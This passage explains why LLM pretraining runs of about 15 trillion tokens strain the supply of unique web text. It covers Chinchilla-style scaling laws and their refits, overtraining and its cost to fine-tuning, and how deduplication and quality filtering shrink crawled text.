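# Long-horizon pretraining: why training runs of 15 trillion tokens need so much unique text

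## Tokens, budgets and unique data: the argument in outline

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the network to predict what comes next from the text so far. The model acquires its command of language and most of its factual knowledge during pretraining. Afterwards, in post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or use tools.

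Developers measure the length of a pretraining run in tokens, the short pieces that software cuts text into. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word. Since 2024, many leading models have trained on 15 trillion tokens or more. Researchers call runs of many trillions of tokens "long-horizon", as opposed to test runs of about one trillion or fewer. The best filtered collections of web text hold far less than 15 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, so a long run has to repeat the same text several times, or the developer has to find or generate more. Research on the drawbacks of these options, and on when they make text rather than computing power the limit on pretraining, began in earnest in 2023.

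### Predicting the next token

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama team, Meta, 2024) describes one with 128,000 entries that averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The team's previous tokenizer averaged 3.17, so the new one splits the same sample into about a fifth fewer tokens. Token counts from different models are therefore only roughly comparable. At 3.94 characters each, 15 trillion tokens of English would be something like ten trillion words.

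At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits, so a lower loss means better prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce the average loss. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

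Loss on the training text is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a model can lower it by memorising. Developers therefore judge a model by its held-out loss, the loss on text they kept out of training. Held-out loss can also mislead if the held-out text is too similar to the training text, because better memorising then looks like greater intelligence. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model of that name, quotes OpenAI's researchers worrying about this. Their best test text is the company's internal code, which they know is not on the web.

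Measuring loss on held-out text matters most when a model sees the same text repeatedly. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same data. They report loss on held-out text because heavy repetition can cause extreme overfitting, in which a model's close fit to its training text does not carry over to other text.

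### A ten-token corpus

Suppose the whole training corpus is the sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the dog slept", each word counts as one token, and a model with five parameters trains on the corpus three times.

| Quantity | Symbol | Toy run |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens: tokens in the corpus after removing duplicates | U | 10 |
| Epochs: passes over the unique tokens | R | 3 |
| Token budget: all tokens processed, repeats included | D = R × U | 30 |
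| Parameters | N | 5 |
| Tokens per parameter | D/N | 6 |

"Unique" here means that copied passages have been removed. Repeated words still count, so all three occurrences of "the" in the sentence count towards U. If the corpus file contained the whole sentence twice, it would be 20 tokens long but U would still be 10. A developer who did not notice the copy would believe the model had made one pass over the data when it had in effect made two.

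The toy run is data-constrained, meaning its budget of 30 tokens exceeds the 10 unique tokens available. By the third pass, the model may predict "slept" after "the dog" with near certainty. That lowers the training loss, but it doesn't help the model predict a held-out sentence such as "the dog sat on the mat" and may make its prediction worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced this way of splitting a budget into unique tokens and repeats. They use R for the extra passes only, so a run that reads everything once has an R of 0 and the toy run has an R of 2. Adding 1 to their R gives the total number of passes, which is the R in D = R × U.

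In a real run the developer keeps one such account for each source of text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the accounts for Soofi S, a model pretrained on about 27 trillion tokens. For the first and longest phase, the team listed about 16.35 trillion tokens of source text. Multiplying each source by its number of epochs gave a pool of about 23.05 trillion, and the run drew about 20 trillion from that pool. One source, a collection of web pages containing computer code, held 427.9 billion tokens and supplied 1,283.7 billion over three epochs. Good German text is scarce, and the team used the best tenth of one German web crawl for 8.4 epochs. They left out the large collections of medium-quality web text by giving them zero epochs.

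Droste and colleagues call the figures after multiplication "effective tokens", which count every repeat of a text in full. The 16.35 trillion figure is an imprecise value of U because the team took the counts from the sources' own descriptions, which rest on different tokenizers. Some of the sources also consist of machine-made rewrites of web pages, and it is not obvious whether a rewrite is a new text or a repeat. Still, the team disclosed more than most developers, who usually publish a single total that gives D but leaves R and U unknown.

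### Where 15 trillion comes from

The 15 trillion figure dates from 18 April 2024, when Meta (2024) announced the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. The previous generation, Llama 2, had used 1.8 trillion. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which added a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists "15T+" tokens for all three sizes. The Llama team's paper gives 15.6 trillion for the largest. It also puts the corpus at about 15 trillion tokens, which is consistent with roughly one pass through the data.

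The word "horizon" comes from *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA asked what dataset a run as long as Llama 3.1's needs. The best public datasets of the time, such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, were made by strictly filtering Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and discarding around 90% of the text. These datasets had earned their reputation in fairly short runs, where a small, excellent dataset is enough; the DCLM team's own model, for example, trained for 2.6 trillion tokens. Su and colleagues pointed out that a run of 15 trillion tokens would repeat the same dataset many times, so they built a "long-horizon pretraining dataset" with more distinct text.

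Budgets have since grown, and 15 trillion tokens is now an ordinary length for a large run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 550-billion-parameter model, gives a "total horizon of 20 trillion tokens", with data chosen mainly for variety in the first 15 trillion and for quality in the last 5 trillion. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of published specifications, Meta trained one Llama 4 model on about 22 trillion tokens and another on about 40 trillion, though these totals may not be all text because the models also take images as input.

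### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that unique text limits pretraining is a chain, and each link is open to challenge.

1. Compute sets a token budget. A developer who can afford a given number of arithmetic operations has to divide them between a larger model and a longer run, and experiments on many small models indicate which division gives the lowest loss. As compute grows, the best run gets longer. Some developers go further and train a small model well past that point, because a small model is cheaper to run once it is finished. Their token budget then reflects the cost of serving users as much as the cost of training.

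2. The supply of filtered unique text is smaller than the budget. Su and colleagues put DCLM at 3.8 trillion tokens, of which only about 1 trillion are unique. Filling a 15-trillion-token run from it alone would take 15 epochs. No one trains a general model that way, since the mix also includes code, mathematics, books and other languages; in Llama 3's, general knowledge made up only about half. The shortage also depends on how strict the filter is, because a looser one lets through more text of lower quality.

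3. Repetition fills the gap. This is a choice as much as a necessity. The Soofi team had large pools of medium-quality text to hand and preferred to go over better text two to six times. Others let in more of the lower-quality text, or have a language model write new versions of the good documents.

4. Repetition loses value. One pass does not extract everything a text has to teach, so a second is worth something, but it should be worth less than a pass over new text of the same quality. What matters is how fast the value falls. If the second, third and fourth readings are nearly as good as the first, a fourfold shortage of text costs almost nothing. If they are not, or if later readings do active damage, then the shortage puts a ceiling on what more compute can buy.

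Muennighoff and colleagues note that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than a large model would need, and they give about 100 million tokens as a realistic amount for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. Whether English has enough text is disputed, and the answer depends on how strictly the text is filtered and how much a model gains from seeing it again. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, starts from the premise that compute is growing much faster than the web text available for pretraining. If so, a gap that is tolerable now for English will widen over time.

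### The binding constraint

Unique text limits pretraining when it is the binding constraint, meaning that a small increase in unique text would lower held-out loss more than the same proportional increase in any other input, given the current amounts of the rest. The increases have to be proportional, say ten percent of each input, because tokens and chip-hours can't be compared directly. Muennighoff and colleagues separate two questions that this definition combines. Allocation is how best to divide the resources one has, and return is what additional resources would be worth. The binding constraint is the input with the highest return, assuming the developer has already allocated resources sensibly.

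A run can be data-constrained without text being its binding constraint. Suppose the developer with the ten-token corpus and the budget of 30 could have either ten percent more compute, enough to process 33 tokens, or ten percent more text, an eleventh unique token. If the third reading of the corpus still teaches the model nearly as much as the first did, the developer should take the compute, even though the run is data-constrained by definition. If the third reading teaches next to nothing, the developer should take the extra token. Establishing that text is the binding constraint therefore requires knowing how much the model learns from repeated text, as well as the token counts.

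Kim and colleagues study pretraining with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute, so text is the only possible constraint. Actual developers are somewhere short of this extreme, and they rarely say how far. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 included in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI said it worked "in a compute-constrained environment" up to GPT-4 and was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data from GPT-4.5 onward. This is good evidence that at least one leading laboratory shifted from being limited by compute towards being limited by data. But OpenAI gave no numbers, and "some aspects" could mean anything from a few specialised subjects to most of the corpus.

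The answer also depends on the size of the model. For example, the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models had nearly the same token budget, but the 8B model processed about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 405B model about 39. Training took 1.46 million GPU-hours for the 8B model and 30.84 million for the 405B model.

The developer of the 8B model has fixed its size in advance to keep it cheap to run, so extra compute can go only into more tokens, which soon means repeating text. But with 1,900 tokens for every parameter, the model cannot retain much of any particular document, so a second pass over a document may be nearly as useful as the first. The developer of the 405B model can use extra compute to train a larger model instead of a longer run, which reduces the demand for text. However, the 405B model also has far more capacity to memorise its training data, and if it does so, each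 repeat becomes less useful and each new document more useful.

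## How scaling laws turn compute into a token budget

A developer usually gets one attempt at a large pretraining run and has to choose the model's size and token budget before seeing any results. The usual method is to train many small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend it to the size of the real run. Most of today's token budgets derive from the Chinchilla scaling law, which a DeepMind team published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, then used the results to design Chinchilla, the model the law is named after.

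### The Chinchilla law

The law gives the final loss L of a model as the sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to their runs. E is the loss that remains however large the model and however long the run, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss from the model being too small to represent the patterns in the text. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training on too few tokens.

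*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best available constants for the DeepMind experiments. The team, from the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's figures and refitted the law. The results were E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, with loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For Llama 3.1 405B and its 15.6 trillion tokens, these constants give a floor of 1.82, a size term of 0.044 and a data term of 0.031. Nearly all the loss is the floor, and more compute can reduce only the two small terms. These figures are a long extrapolation, since the longest DeepMind run used about a thirtieth as many tokens as Llama.

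Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to training runs that used each text at most once, so D counts only tokens the model has not seen before. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out that this limits the law's use when text repeats. They and others have built versions that allow for repetition.

### Why tokens grow with the square root of compute

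Training compute is about six operations per parameter per token, or C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against an exact count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the exact count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the approximation.

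Now suppose a developer could add one percent to the parameters or one percent to the tokens. Either costs one percent more compute. If one of them lowered the loss by more, the developer should move compute towards it, so at the best split the two gains are equal. One percent more parameters removes about α percent of the size term, and one percent more tokens removes about β percent of the data term. The best split therefore satisfies

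α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two exponents are close in most fits. If they were exactly equal, this condition would fix the ratio of tokens to parameters at a single value r for every budget. Then D = rN and C = 6rN², which gives

N = √(C/6r) and D = √(rC/6)

Model size and token count both grow with the square root of compute, so four times the compute goes into a model twice as large trained on twice as many tokens. With the slightly unequal exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the token budget grows 1.96 times instead of 2.

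Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, which has become the rule of thumb. At that ratio, the compute formula becomes C = 120N².

| Training compute (operations) | Best model size | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 560 billion parameters | 11 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion parameters | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion parameters | 180 trillion |

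The demand for tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute raises it only tenfold. This eases concerns about running out of text.

An earlier scaling law had implied a much smaller token budget. Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look worse than they were. Scaling up GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) by Kaplan's exponents to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B gives a budget of about 1.1 trillion tokens, which a single well-filtered web dataset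 could supply.

The DeepMind team tested its answer by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The team acknowledged that it had compared only two large runs, with none at intermediate scales. It estimated that the best model size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose the top of that range, which meant training on fewer tokens, partly because the available text was limited. Chinchilla still trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times.

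### How far the refits move the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters in three ways. One of them, a direct fit of the three-term formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, rather than the well-known 20. For a 520-billion-parameter model, the direct fit gave a budget of 43.5 trillion tokens, while the other two methods gave 11.0 and 13.4 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the fitting software, which had stopped before it reached the best constants. Their corrected fit gives a ratio of around 20, in agreement with the other methods.

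Later analyses of the DeepMind data have reached similar results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes in the original paper differed by up to 15.2% from a standard calculation based on the models' dimensions. They refitted the law under three readings of the sizes and got a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter each time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curves, including a neural network, fit the same data better than the three-term formula does, but the exponents for the best split of compute barely change, at 0.513 for parameters and 0.487 for tokens.

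Newer experiments are less reassuring, because the answer depends on the formula. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares two formulas on the same set of runs and finds that their recommended model sizes agree only over a small range of compute. The largest disagreement comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a team at Meta. They showed that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model is very large for its tokens or very small for them, and they corrected this by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

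L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the new formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Fitting it to a public collection of 404 runs gave a k of about 0.4 and cut the error on held-out longer runs from 1.98% to 0.88%. At a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new one recommends 20 to 40.

The gap in tokens is smaller than the gap in ratios, because D depends on the square root of r. A ratio of 380 at that budget means about 36 trillion tokens, and a ratio of 20 to 40 means 8 to 12 trillion. Still, a developer with 15 trillion good tokens would have enough for the lower ratios but less than half of what the higher one requires. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the collection's largest run, which used only about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Videau and colleagues also found that the best ratio falls as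 compute grows in the public runs but rises in their own, which used a different text mixture and training recipe. Text quality may matter too. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers found that better data lowers the best ratio.

So 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable central estimate for dense models, though at today's scale the token budget could be perhaps a factor of two higher or lower. There is better evidence that the budget grows with the square root of compute than there is for the constant that multiplies it.

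### What the next doubling buys

Doubling the tokens multiplies the data term by 2^−0.366, or 0.78, whatever the starting point. Going from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the data term from 0.0316 to 0.0245, a reduction of 0.007 nats, or about 0.4% of the total loss of a 405B model. Going from 1 to 2 trillion lowers it by 0.019. The uncorrected DeepMind constants give a reduction of 0.013 from 15 to 30 trillion, nearly twice as much, so they overstate the value of more text.

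A loss difference of 0.007 is hard to translate into abilities, but it is easy to compare with the gain from using the same compute for a larger model. Doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the tokens. For the 405B model at 15 trillion tokens, the scaling law predicts that doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.0095 and doubling the tokens would lower it by 0.007, so a larger model is a slightly better use of the compute. For an 8B model at the same token budget, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.037, five times as much as doubling the tokens.

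Under the Chinchilla formula, extra tokens lower the loss equally for large and small models, because the formula adds separate terms for model size and token count. Videau and colleagues measured the interaction between the two and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Extra text therefore helps a large model more than a small one.

### Budgets in practice

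Developers' own reports give the following totals. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token.

| Model | Tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 15.6T | 405B | 405B | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 15T | 8B | 8B | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 14.8T | 671B | 37B | 22 | 400 |
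| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 14T | 27B | 27B | 520 | 520 |
| Qwen3 235B (May 2025) | 36T | 235B | 22B | 150 | 1,600 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (May 2025) | 36T | 0.6B | 0.6B | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 15.5T | 1T | 32B | 15 | 480 |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 23T | 355B | 32B | 65 | 720 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 28.5T | 744B | 40B | 38 | 710 |

Two other 2026 models follow the same pattern. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens, or 36 per total parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, more than double the budget of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pretraining of its Kimi K2 model for about 15 trillion more tokens, though that figure includes both images and text.

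Most of the large models in the table use a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to run for each token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and uses 8 per token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so C is six times active parameters times tokens, and the link between total size and compute that the rule of thumb assumes no longer holds. How much the model can store presumably depends on its total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal, but on 400 per active parameter, which looks twenty times past the optimum.

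The token budget depends heavily on whether the size term counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. A dense model with that compute would need about 3.3 trillion tokens under the rule of 20. But if the size term counts total parameters, each token takes about one-eighteenth of the compute it would in a dense model of the same size. The best budget then rises by the square root of eighteen, to about 14 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. The match may be a coincidence, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, and a parameter in a rarely used expert is probably worth less than one used on every token. GLM-5 is evidence against counting total parameters, since Zhipu AI doubled them from GLM-4.5 but raised both the active parameters and the tokens by about a quarter.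 Either way, the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed for long runs, so even developers with modest compute can run short of unique text.

### Why small models train far past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the finished model. Training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the rule, the same compute would train a 77B model on 1.5 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's size and token count. The corrected law predicts a lower loss for the 77B model, 1.97 against 2.02 for the 8B model.

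The larger model would also take nearly ten times as much compute to run. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 77B model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ more operations per token than the 8B model. After about 5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular model reaches quickly, those extra operations equal the compute used for the whole training run.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended the scaling law to include the cost of serving users as well as the cost of training. They found that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla optimum. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though a law fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated the gains at such extremes. Prediction worked better in *Language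 models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which fitted a law to 104 small models, some of them trained far past the optimum. That law predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the Chinchilla ratio, from experiments that took 300 times less compute.

A small model's token budget therefore has no natural stopping point, and developers set it in different ways. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, from the 0.6B model to the 235B one. Google scaled the budget with size, from 2 trillion tokens for Gemma 3 1B to 14 trillion for the 27B model. A small model's budget can vary much more than the compute-optimal calculation implies, and the gain from lengthening it is small. Under the corrected law, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens could lower its loss by at most another 0.032, even with unlimited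 fresh text.

### The fine-tuning cost of overtraining

Those gains are in the base model, before post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains remain after post-training. They used three open models, one with 1 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, whose developers had released snapshots from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned each snapshot, mostly to follow instructions, and chose the learning rate separately for each to make the comparison fair.

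The base model always improved with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning on one popular dataset, the 1B model (OLMo-1B) did worse with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than with 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which put it back at the level of the 1.5 trillion token snapshot. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In the 1B model it began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. They saw no decline in the 7B OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per parameter. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, which nobody has shown, Llama 3.1 8B would be just below it at 1,900 tokens per parameter.

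Their explanation is that a longer run leaves the parameters more fragile, so the same adjustment destroys more of what the model learned. The snapshots alone could not establish this, because the learning rate falls during a run, so later snapshots differ in both token count and learning rate. To separate the two effects, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters, and the noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens.

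Later work has pointed to the learning rate as a main cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully replace the original account, since sensitivity grew with tokens in Springer's small models even though they all had the same kind of decay.

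If the decay is responsible, leaving it out should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained 1B and 8B models at a constant learning rate. The base models were worse, with the 8B model's validation loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative. After fine-tuning, the same models performed better, by 0.3 points on average at 1B and 1.1 points at 8B, and the advantage held in a longer run of 2 trillion tokens. The margins are small, but they reverse the ranking by pretraining loss.

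*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same Carnegie Mellon group as the original finding, keeps the decay but changes the training method to steer the model towards parameter values that tolerate small changes. In models of 20 to 150 million parameters, standard training again produced more fragile models as the token budget grew, while models trained with the new method forgot less, by up to 80% on one dataset. The group then took a 1B model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the new method for just 50 billion more. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a copy trained the standard way. Because the fix needs only about one percent of the run's tokens, the damage to fine-tuning looks like a problem of technique that a developer can repair late in training, and a weak reason to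 shorten the run.

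## From web crawl to unique tokens, and why the best filter depends on the length of the run

The web holds far more text than a 15-trillion-token run needs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the raw text behind the DCLM dataset at 240 trillion tokens, drawn from Common Crawl up to the end of 2022. Only about 1 trillion of them, or 0.4%, remain as unique text in the finished dataset. The rest is junk, duplicates, text in other languages and a good deal of usable English.

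How much usable English text a developer loses depends on the processing. Nemotron-CC is a good example because Su and colleagues counted tokens before and after several steps. They started from 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, each the result of one round of crawling.

### Extraction and language

The archive stores web pages as HTML, the code a browser uses to display them. A program called an extractor tries to separate the main text from menus, adverts and cookie notices. Su and colleagues compared two extractors, Trafilatura and Justext, on 13 snapshots. They judged the output of both to be about equally good, but the amount of text extracted differed a lot.

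| Extractor | Rule-based filters | Tokens after deduplication | High-quality tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | yes | 994 billion | 80 billion |
| Justext | yes | 1,380 billion | 104 billion |
| Justext | no | 1,804 billion | 127 billion |

"High quality" here means a score of at least 3 out of 5 from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a small model that estimates how useful a page would be for teaching. Changing only the extractor yielded 29% more high-quality tokens from the same web pages.

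Two language detectors then discard everything that isn't English. When Mohri and colleagues applied an English filter to a random sample of the raw crawl, only 28% of the tokens were left.

### Removing copies

The same press release or software licence can appear on thousands of sites, and Common Crawl collects many pages again in later snapshots. Few of the copies are identical, because details such as dates, menus and footers change, so developers use fuzzy deduplication, which removes near-copies as well as exact ones.

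Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, describe a typical set-up. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and computes a signature from them, made of 14 blocks of 9 numbers. Two documents count as copies if at least one whole block matches. If the documents share a fraction s of their runs, each number matches with probability s, so the chance of catching the pair is

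P = 1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴

That comes to more than 99% for documents that share 90% of their runs, 87% at 80%, and only 3% at 50%. The filter therefore removes most near-copies but keeps most articles that only quote another at length.

Deduplication can remove only the copies it compares with each other. Comparing every document in the whole crawl is hard, so the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM teams split the text into parts, called shards, and removed duplicates within each one. A page with one copy in each of a hundred shards therefore stays in the dataset a hundred times. According to Su and colleagues, about 80% of each dataset consists of near-duplicates as a result. For Nemotron-CC, they compared documents across the whole collection.

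Sharding leaves a larger share of duplicates in the dataset as the crawl grows. Fang and colleagues found 33% near-duplicates in a version of DCLM built from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% in one built from twenty times as many files. If total size grew in proportion to the number of files, the amount of distinct text grew only about fivefold. The quality filter adds to the problem because widely copied pages are more likely to pass it. DCLM contains a larger share of duplicates than RefinedWeb, its loosely filtered parent dataset. The makers of these datasets also had reason to tolerate copies, because removing them all does not always improve the trained model.

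### Rules and classifiers

Most pipelines next apply heuristic filters, fixed rules that remove pages with, for example, too many repeated lines. The last is usually a perplexity filter, which uses a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia and books to remove improbable text.

On the 13 test snapshots, these filters removed 18% of the high-quality tokens and about 24% of the rest, so they were not much better than random removal at sparing good text. Su and colleagues therefore applied the filters only to the lower-quality documents. They trained 8B models for 1 trillion tokens on each version of the data. The models scored 54.1 on MMLU when all the text was filtered, 55.5 when none was, and 57.5 when only the lower-quality text was.

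Differences of a point or so on MMLU mean little. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained the same 7B model ten times with different random seeds and measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The average over the other benchmarks hardly changed between Su's versions. The safest reading is that dropping the rules for good documents doesn't hurt scores and yields more text.

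Developers use classifiers to pick out good documents, and the two best-known ones select very different documents. FineWeb-Edu's rates educational value, while DCLM's was trained to pick out text that resembles instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Su and colleagues ran both on one snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% passed both. DCLM's classifier accepted 22% of the pages that passed FineWeb-Edu's, and FineWeb-Edu's accepted 16% of the pages that passed DCLM's. Dictionary and encyclopedia sites rank near the top of FineWeb-Edu's selection, while DCLM's leans towards question-and-answer sites and blogs.

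A strict filter built on either classifier thus discards most of what the other would keep. Su and colleagues therefore combined several classifiers. They had two large language models grade 460,000 web pages, trained one new classifier on each set of grades, and added DCLM's as a third. Each classifier ranks all documents and sorts them into twenty groups of equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so it needs a high ranking from only one classifier.

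In the test on 13 snapshots, the combination labelled 25% of the tokens as high quality, at least 1.8 times as many as any single classifier (8% to 14%). The 8B models trained on these selections scored 59.4 on average for the combination and 59.0 for the best single classifier, so the extra text did not make the models worse.

They also tested the twenty groups directly. For each group, they took an 8B model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, a third of them from that group. Group 19 was clearly the best. Groups 12 to 18, which hold about 2.5 trillion tokens in the finished dataset, gave almost the same results as one another. So once a developer has used up the best half-trillion tokens, much more text is available at a fairly uniform, somewhat lower quality.

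The last step adds text that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages, 1.9 trillion tokens in all.

### How often a long run would repeat each dataset

A dataset's published size can be several times its unique size. The table shows how many passes over each dataset's unique real tokens it would take to fill a 15-trillion-token run, and how many to supply the 7.2 trillion tokens of web text that NVIDIA used in its own run of that length. For datasets with synthetic text, the figure in brackets counts that text as unique too.

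| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Passes to fill 15T | Passes to fill 7.2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | 0.2T | none | 75 | 36 |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser threshold | 5.4T | 1.1T | none | 14 | 6.5 |
| DCLM | 3.8T | 1.0T | none | 15 | 7.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3T | 4.4T | 1.9T | 3.4 (2.4) | 1.6 (1.1) |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 1.1T | 0.6T | 0.5T | 25 (14) | 12 (6.5) |

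The high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC has fewer total and unique tokens than DCLM. NVIDIA's gain in volume comes from the full dataset, which is filtered more loosely and has four times as many unique real tokens as DCLM.

### One trillion tokens: the strict filter wins

Su and colleagues trained 8B models for 1 trillion tokens each. Web text made up 73% of the mix and came from the dataset under test. The other 27% was a fixed blend of books, patents, papers, code, conversations and Wikipedia.

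| Source of the web text | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser threshold | 42.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 59.0 | 60.1 |

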